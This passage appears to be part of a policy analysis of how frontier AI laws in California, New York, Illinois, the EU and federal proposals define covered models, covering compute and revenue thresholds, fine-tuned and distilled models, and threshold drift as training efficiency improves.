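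### An annual review that cannot change the law

Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to make sure they could update a threshold's value and replace the measure itself. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions but cannot change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the Legislature on any changes that the law's three main definitions need.

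"Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules.

According to the committee's analysis, the department may recommend criteria other than compute and revenue, including ones based on a model's capabilities. But under the law's instructions, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. These instructions mostly favour compute over capability tests, so a department that followed them closely would have good reason to keep a compute threshold even if it no longer identified the most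 capable models.

The Legislature can also ignore the department's recommendations, and the threshold stays at 10^26 until it passes another bill. If that bill followed SB 53's timetable, signed in September and in effect in January, a change the department recommends by January 2027 would begin in January 2028.

That makes the first review important. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. The Center for Data Innovation has already called for a legal definition that changes as the technology does.

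### New York replaces its own definition with California's

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, plus some cheaper models distilled from them. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the other differences from California's law. RAISE had a single tier, for "large developers" that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. It barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it exempted accredited universities when they were doing academic research.

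Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

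The amendments (New York State Senate, 2026) repeal the whole article and replace it with a new one, whose definitions are almost word for word those of SB 53. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, calls this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states adopt California's rules.

Replacing the cost test with a revenue test moved some developers up and others down. Two invented companies show how:

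- A start-up with $200 million in revenue spends $300 million on computing for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the original RAISE Act it had every duty. Under the amended Act it has only the lighter ones.
- A conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue spends $80 million on a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The original Act did not cover it. Under the amended Act it is a large frontier developer with every duty.

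The amended law covers more models than the original, but applies its heavier duties according to the developer's revenue. Revenue is a better test than training compute if the main concern is whether a company can afford the paperwork. But if the duties exist because the model may be dangerous, it is odd to give the start-up fewer of them, since its model took nearly three times as much computing to train.

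New York kept some rules of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California allows 15 days from discovery. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that large frontier developers must also file disclosure statements every two years. They pay assessments to fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which runs the scheme. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Unlike SB 53, the amended Act has no whistleblower protections.

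Starting in 2028, the new office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend updates to the law. The department can also make rules. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so changing it would probably take a vote of the legislature, as in California.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the act is modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. The act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as those laws.

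The Illinois law's main addition is the independent audit that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other state had required one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from shortly before final passage, requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

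The audit checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, which is easier to determine than whether its model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass. Even so, the audit lets outsiders regularly see documents that the public sees only in redacted form, if at all.

The table combines the three state laws. The middle columns show which tier each duty applies to, and the last column shows where the states differ.

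| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Differences between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes | None |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | None |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
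| Report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours | Yes | Yes | None |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | California's rules; Illinois has its own, New York has none |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes | From 2028 in Illinois |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes | None |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | None |
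| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | No | Yes | New York and Illinois only |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Yes | Illinois only, from 2028 |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few obligations before something goes wrong. Its report on a new model needs to include only the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Most companies publish these facts anyway. Many more obligations apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

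Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues say the Illinois Act adds to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard, since the main developers operate in all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case on which models count, because a developer can do one compute calculation and one revenue calculation for all three states. But a developer still has to meet different deadlines and deal with three authorities.

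Other states may not follow the same pattern. According to CSIS, a Massachusetts bill uses the thresholds in SB 53, but a Michigan bill sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing to develop, if the developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. The bill would therefore cover cheaper models from companies with large research budgets.

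### Federal proposals and a new definition from Washington

A federal law could replace the state definitions. Congress had not passed one by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Proposals that year included a draft called the Great American AI Act and a House bill called the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) says could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. In October, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked another draft, written by Anthropic, for setting the threshold at 10^25 operations. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On Epoch's count for May 2026, lowering the threshold from 10^26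 to 10^25 would have raised the number of models above it from three to about eighteen.

All three states let developers meet some state duties by following federal standards that are at least as strict. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it directs the Department of Technology to align the definitions it recommends with a federal one if that fits the Act's purposes. California's threshold, which came from a federal order, could therefore change if the federal government adopts a new one.

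The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal framework to replace them. But the administration became more interested in checking powerful models itself after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. Anthropic had reported that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help.

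An executive order followed in June. CSIS describes it as a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to models before release. The CSIS account doesn't mention a compute threshold, and it is unclear how the government decides which models the framework covers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. Those agreements depend on which company makes a model, so they can work without a general definition of "frontier".

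The government soon went beyond voluntary access. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the June order says it does not require licences.

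The government has not published a test for this system. It acted against particular models, and its concern about Mythos suggests that hacking ability mattered more than size. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer can work out before training whether the state laws will cover a model, but it has no comparable way to predict whether the federal government will try to delay the model's release.

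## When a fine-tuned or distilled model counts as a new model

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. The new model can have much of the original's ability while using a tiny fraction of the training compute. A law based on training compute therefore has to settle whether the original developer's compute counts towards the new model's total. It also has to settle whether the company that trained the original, the company that changed it, or both are responsible for the new model.

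Fine-tuning adjusts the original model's parameters, while distillation trains a separate, usually smaller model on the outputs of another model. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites Gemini Flash, a series of models that Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper option.

Originally, distillation often meant training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model gave each possible output. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the word now also covers training on a stronger model's written answers, or using that model to grade the student's work during reinforcement learning. A company can do both through an ordinary account, without the teacher's parameters. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models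 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but it does not specify when the company that modifies it becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

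Suppose a company fine-tunes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain on 33 trillion tokens. Each token takes roughly the same arithmetic in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so to reach a third of the original compute, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, or roughly 75,000 long books, would take 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 0.03% of the original compute.

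The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a bigger model. Under a fixed threshold, companies that modify big models would have become providers after training on much less new data than companies that modify small ones.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. The table applies both versions of the rule to a lower-tier model with the same training compute as Kimi K2 and to a hypothetical systemic-risk model.

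| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows this | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fixed figures are usually stricter, because each is a third of the lowest compute that normally puts a model in its tier. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $23,000. If the original developer hasn't disclosed its model's training compute, a start-up could therefore become a provider after a fairly cheap modification.

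This is less likely to happen with closed models. Companies usually fine-tune those through the original developer's service, and the Commission says that control of the parameters may be important in deciding who made the modification. The fixed figures matter more for open-weight models whose developers have not revealed how much data they used.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are less definite and treat crossing the one-third threshold only as an indication of a significant change. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

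That difference matters because, as *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) points out, a modification can substantially change a model's risks without much compute. The paper cites Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count fine-tuning, distillation and changes to a model's core architecture among the modifications that can do this. Under the guidelines' main test, a company that made a model much better at designing pathogens could be the provider of the modified model even if the training took 1% of the original compute, but a company that relied only on the FAQ would conclude that it was not.

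Most businesses that build on these models are far from meeting either test. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a GPT-4 chatbot platform. The company changes the prompts and lets the chatbots search clients' documents, but it does not train the model. It concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway.

### What a modifier has to do

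When a modifier becomes a provider, its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The burden is much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the other upper-tier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how they could, because the modifier has to test the whole model to find out, for example, whether it has become better at hacking.

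Modifying a lower-tier model can also move it into the upper tier, because the compute used to train the original model counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a company modified DeepSeek-V4-Pro using another 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would be the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk.

If the company used 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would still exceed 10^25 FLOP, but the modification would be only about 5% of the original compute, so the company would not normally become the provider. DeepSeek would not have done the extra training either. The guidelines do not explain who, if anyone, would have to notify the Commission.

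Models already on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply, which causes another problem. Endal and colleagues say it is unclear how a company that substantially modifies one of these models during that time can meet its own duties before the original provider has to meet any.

### Who is responsible for smaller modifications

Below the one-third threshold, the modifier normally has no duties as a model provider. Someone may still need to update the model's documentation, because fine-tuning on new data can change the model's biases and risks. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it did not make.

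That reading is doubtful because the rule that later work counts as part of the same model covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf. Requiring DeepSeek to document every version that others produce from its published parameters would also be impractical. But if the original provider is not responsible for these changes, nobody is, which Orrick acknowledges could undermine the Act's aim of transparency.

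Orrick also suggests an exception that would make a company the provider if it releases the modified model under its own name or trademark. Companies often give fine-tuned models their own names, so a broad version of this exception would make many of them providers even when their changes fall below the one-third threshold. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes the provider only if the change is significant.

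The Act requires the original provider to give information to the companies that build on its model, but does not require those companies to give information back. Orrick therefore advises original providers to use contracts. A contract can require the modifier to report its changes, allow audits, limit what it may change, and make it pay if its breach leads to a fine for the provider.

This works for a closed model with paying customers. An open-source provider has less freedom, because it might lose the exemption if its licence required people to report every modification.

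The guidelines also do not specify whether several small modifications by the same company add up. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, since the Act counts training compute cumulatively. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a newer FAQ from the Commission's AI Office bases the shift in responsibility for a modified model on the level of modification and on who has operational control of the resulting system.

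### A small model distilled from a systemic-risk model

Distillation fits the one-third rule poorly because the student has its own parameters. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and puts it above the systemic-risk threshold. The company then uses the teacher to generate 4 trillion tokens of unpublished text and trains a student with 8 billion parameters on all of it. The student's compute total depends on which of these steps are counted.

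| What the total includes | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Training the student and writing the text | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Training the student, writing the text and training the teacher | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The first total puts the student above the general-purpose threshold of 10^23. The Commission compares the second total with the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and the total is less than a fifth of that. The third total has no legal effect because a teacher's training does not count. The student is therefore in the lower tier, unless its capabilities or impact put it in the upper one.

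The exclusion is an exception to the Commission's general rule, which counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The teacher's training contributes to the student's capabilities, but if that compute counted in full, a tiny model trained only to summarise emails, using examples from a systemic-risk model, would have a total above 10^25 FLOP. Neither excluding the teacher's compute nor counting it in full measures how much ability the student gained from the teacher, which can range from almost none to most of the teacher's ability.

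If the student's developer uses another company's closed model as the teacher, it may not be able to calculate the second total, because the compute used to generate the text depends on the teacher's active parameters, which are usually secret. In this example, the outcome would be the same even if the teacher had twice as many active parameters, because the total would be only 3.4 × 10^24.

It is also unclear whether distillation is a modification. If the Commission treated it as one, it would compare the student's compute with a third of the teacher's, which here is 8 × 10^24. The student is well below that, so a company that distilled someone else's teacher would not count as the student's provider, even though it trained the student. It makes more sense to treat the student as a new model and the company that trained it as the provider.

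It is less clear whether a distilled model counts as new when one company makes both the teacher and the student, as Google does with Gemini Flash. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they count a provider's later development of a model as part of that model. A student could therefore fall within its teacher's life cycle and be subject to the same upper-tier duties. But the rules on counting compute allow for the two to be separate models. A student with its own large pretraining run is probably separate, since the Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with that run.

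### Fine-tuning a frontier model under SB 53

California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to the original training total, with no equivalent of the one-third rule. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the result is still above the 10^26 threshold and is therefore a frontier model, however little compute the company adds. It is less clear whether the company becomes a frontier developer.

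Two clauses in the definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, support different readings. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications for one. That computing power includes what is used for the original training run and for the modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

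On the broad reading, the company is a frontier developer. Fine-tuning is training, so the company has trained a frontier model, and the original training run counts toward the specifications. The word "preceding" also suggests that legislators had in mind developers who build on an earlier model.

On the narrow reading, the company that fine-tuned the model is not a frontier developer, because the law's test is how much computing power *the person* has used. This company used very little, and another company used the rest. "The developer" in the second clause would then mean a company that continues to work on its own model.

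The table compares both readings with the EU's one-third test. Company A trains the original and company B modifies it.

| A's training (FLOP) | B's modification (FLOP) | Is B a provider in the EU? | Is B a frontier developer in California? Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | No | Yes | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

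The narrow reading is more convincing for light fine-tuning. Under the broad reading, a bank with $1 billion in revenue that fine-tuned an open frontier model on its customer letters would be a large frontier developer, with all the heavier duties. That would conflict with the law's instructions for reviewing its definitions, which reserve "frontier developer" for developers who are themselves at the frontier.

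The narrow reading is weaker in the middle row. Company B has used a great deal of computing power and taken a model from below the threshold to above it, yet under that reading neither company would be a frontier developer because of that model.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that, under nearly identical wording in New York's law, later training could take a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not. It advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them, but does not say when it would.

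The question may be hypothetical for now, because few known models used more than 10^26 operations in training. An open-weight model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The question also matters mainly for big companies, because smaller frontier developers face no civil penalties under SB 53. The Legislature could settle it by adopting clearer wording after the state's first review of the definitions.

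### New York's clause on distilled models

SB 53 does not mention distillation, so a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also covered any model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold.

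The New York State Senate bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This would cover training on the larger model's written answers, but probably not reinforcement learning in which the larger model only grades the smaller one's attempts, although developers now call that distillation too. The bill also did not specify how similar the capabilities had to be, and the smaller model is often weaker than the larger one.

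As Gluck notes, the Act's $100 million minimum for a developer's total spending on frontier training also limited the clause's effect. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made a frontier model under the Act but would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have affected the biggest developers, by applying the same rules to some of the lighter models they distil from their own frontier models.

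*RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes a version of the bill that covered a distilled model only if the model it was distilled from met the ordinary compute and cost thresholds itself. That wording would not have covered a model distilled from another distilled model.

The argument for such a clause is that a compute threshold misses abilities a model gets from its teacher. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, which discusses a federal bill against foreign distillation, Maldonado (2026) warns that distilled models may inherit a frontier system's capabilities, which could support an adversary's military and intelligence work. If a law regulates a model because of what it can do, it is odd to exempt a cheaper copy that can do much the same.

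Opponents feared the law would affect too many people. In a letter to New York's legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers, objected to placing duties on companies because they build AI derived from frontier models. It warned that leading developers would restrict their open releases and that start-ups would lose models they depend on. Distillation is common, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini models to some extent.

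The $100 million condition addresses much of this objection, because few start-ups or research groups spend that much on frontier models. The concern about open releases remains, since the companies that make them may well spend more. The AI Alliance also argued that compute is a poor measure of risk because small, efficient models already compete with the largest ones. That is a good criticism of the 10^26 threshold, but it supports covering distilled models.

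The evidence on how much distillation adds is thin. Sokhansanj compares the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each Chinese company: 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek, which nevertheless makes some of China's most powerful models. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the number of exchanges does not measure their usefulness, and DeepSeek may have distilled other models. Sokhansanj wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities before lawmakers add stronger restrictions.

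New York dropped the distillation clause in March 2026, when it adopted California's definitions. Cooley lists the removal among the changes but gives no reason for it. Hochul's objection that the bill lacked specificity was general, though it would have been a fair criticism of the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities".

MultiState says that distilled models are now outside the law, which is true unless training the student model itself takes more than 10^26 operations. Because New York copied California's definitions, its law also leaves unclear whether companies that fine-tune frontier models count as frontier developers. The state's Department of Financial Services may be able to clarify this by rule, but it probably could not bring back the distillation clause.

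## What a fixed compute line covers as training changes

The American threshold has stayed at 10^26 operations since October 2023. Developers now spend far more on chips, so models that are nowhere near the best of their day will increasingly pass the threshold. Developers also get more ability out of each operation, so some of the best models never reach it. Both are cases of definitional drift, in which a term comes to cover different models although its wording stays the same. The two effects do not cancel out, because they add and remove different models.

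### Counting the models above each threshold

Most counts of covered models come from Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from whatever developers publish. When the European Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's figure for general-purpose models. Another 126 might have passed it. For the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch listed 33 models in mid-2025 and named 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. The table adds the May 2026 counts that CSIS cites.

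| Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Models above it | Possibly above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | July 2025 | At least 201 | 126 |
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33 | 22 |
| 10^25 | May 2026 | About 18 | Not given |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2 | Not given |
| 10^26 | May 2026 | 3 | Not given |

A finished model's training compute cannot shrink, so the drop from 33 models to about 18 must come from a change in what Epoch or CSIS counted. The later figure may leave out the weaker estimates. Epoch rated nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative, and eight of those ten had no compute figure.

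When a developer had published too little information, Epoch often estimated a model's training compute from its test scores. It fitted a curve linking compute to scores for models whose training compute was known, then used the curve to find the compute that matched the other model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it.

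Errors of that size matter most for models near a threshold. The two models above 10^26 in mid-2025 were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. By May 2026 the models above 10^26 included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch had earlier put at 6.4 × 10^25, but no longer included Claude Opus 4. Both models had come out before the first count, so the estimates had changed.

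### The projection to 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in each year to 2030. Epoch first estimated the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying likely spending on chips by computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. If past trends continue, the largest run will grow 4.6-fold a year and require a $200 billion cluster by 2030.

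Epoch then assumed that the compute used by other models would be spread below that of the largest one much as it had been from 2010 to 2024, with a few models close behind and many using far less. It drew each year's expected number of models at random from that pattern and counted how many passed the threshold. The median result was 10 models by the start of 2026, about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

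Two other scenarios show how much the forecast depends on investment and competition. In the conservative one, spending levels off once developers finish the clusters they are already building, and only about three models a year come close to the largest. In the aggressive one, the biggest cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models are near the frontier in 2030.

| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
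|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, "frontier model" would become a much less exclusive category. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP, a frontier level of compute in 2025, to be about average in 2030 among the models it tracks. Its *AI in 2030* estimates that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If Grok-3 is taken as the largest model of 2025, a model just above California's threshold would use about one 4,600th as much compute as the largest model in 2030. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would keep the category small only for a while, because the same projection puts more than 100 models above that figure by 2030.

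A regulator could have to deal with even more models than Epoch projects. Epoch includes only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, record-setting or historically important. That makes little difference near the frontier, but well below it the true total could be four times as high. Epoch also counts one model per training run, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it as one. A law that treats each fine-tuned version as a frontier model, as SB 53 does on one reading, would cover more.

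The EU's lower threshold catches more models sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The AI Office would need either many more staff or a higher threshold.

So far, the known count is well below Epoch's projection for 10^26. The median projection was 10 models by the start of 2026, but the May 2026 list had three, all released in 2025. Developers may have trained other models of that size without revealing enough for anyone to tell. They may also have needed less compute than Epoch expected. Epoch had warned that its projection left out improvements in algorithms because their effect on investment was too hard to judge.

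### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Anthropic gave the first firm evidence that lower compute is at least part of the explanation. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less. According to IT之家, he said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need. Developers usually keep these figures secret, and he acknowledged that publishing them would help Anthropic's competitors.

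The statement does not give a total for any model or specify which models were below the threshold or how large a majority "most" is. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took it to be about Anthropic's frontier models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that it covers all the Claude models released that year, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. He guessed that several versions of the mid-priced Opus model were below the threshold. If he is right, his earlier estimate of about 3 × 10^26 for one generation of Opus was at least three times too high.

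Anthropic's method of counting compute is also only partly known. backslashN reports a follow-up from McCandlish confirming that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That answers the most obvious objection, but counting other items could still put a model over 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and post-training. Its developer also used a model with 500 billion active parameters to write 15 trillion tokens of unpublished training text, which took another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the compute for that text would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The EU's rules count it, but SB 53 probably doesn't.

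Nesov suspects that Anthropic made one Claude version by continuing to train an earlier one. If so, the EU's rules would also count the compute used in the earlier training, and SB 53 probably would too, so a figure for the latest stage alone would be too low.

The disclosure probably changes little for the EU, where a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is still in the upper tier. McCandlish expects that a 10^25 line, which Anthropic has proposed for American rules, would cover more Claude models, so at least some of them must lie between the two figures.

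In California, some duties cover a frontier developer's smaller models and others do not. Under the definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model with more than 10^26 operations. If Mythos or Fable passed that threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a Claude model below the threshold, it does not have to publish the reports and risk assessments required for each new frontier model, but SB 53's whistleblower provisions still apply.

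### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. These include any change that lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, such as a better model design, cleaner training data or a more effective way to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI found estimates of the overall gain ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, a difference that becomes much larger as the yearly gains compound.

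Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After two years it has fallen ninefold, so a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year (FLOP) | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
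| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

A model with the same ability takes almost four years to fall below the EU's threshold at the slowest rate and about 17 months at the fastest. In every row, it immediately falls outside California's category because any saving takes its training compute below 10^26.

The price of a given level of ability falls faster than the training compute needed to reach it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model on the test, and it falls because of cheaper chips and more efficient software as well as smaller models. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell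 much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Applying the 13-fold rate to training compute would wrongly imply that, after two years, a model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. That estimate is about 19 times lower than the one the threefold rate gives.

At Heim and Koessler's rates, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. If training efficiency tripled each year, training a model of the same ability would cost about $8 million after two years at unchanged computing prices, or $4 million if the computing a dollar buys had also doubled. Only the efficiency gain lowers the number of operations, which can bring a model of that ability under a compute threshold. Cheaper computing by itself has the opposite effect, because more developers can then afford to train models above the threshold.

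Algorithmic progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its base models predicted code they had not been trained on. Log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

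More compute could explain some of the change. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by a staff member at METR, the organisation that published the analysis, who thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that test results have not sped up to match, and that researchers disagree about why. The threefold rate could therefore be too low for 2026, though a sevenfold faster fall in this measure does not mean that algorithms improved seven times as fast.

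### Reinforcement learning

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal to use pretraining loss as a basis for limits on AI development.

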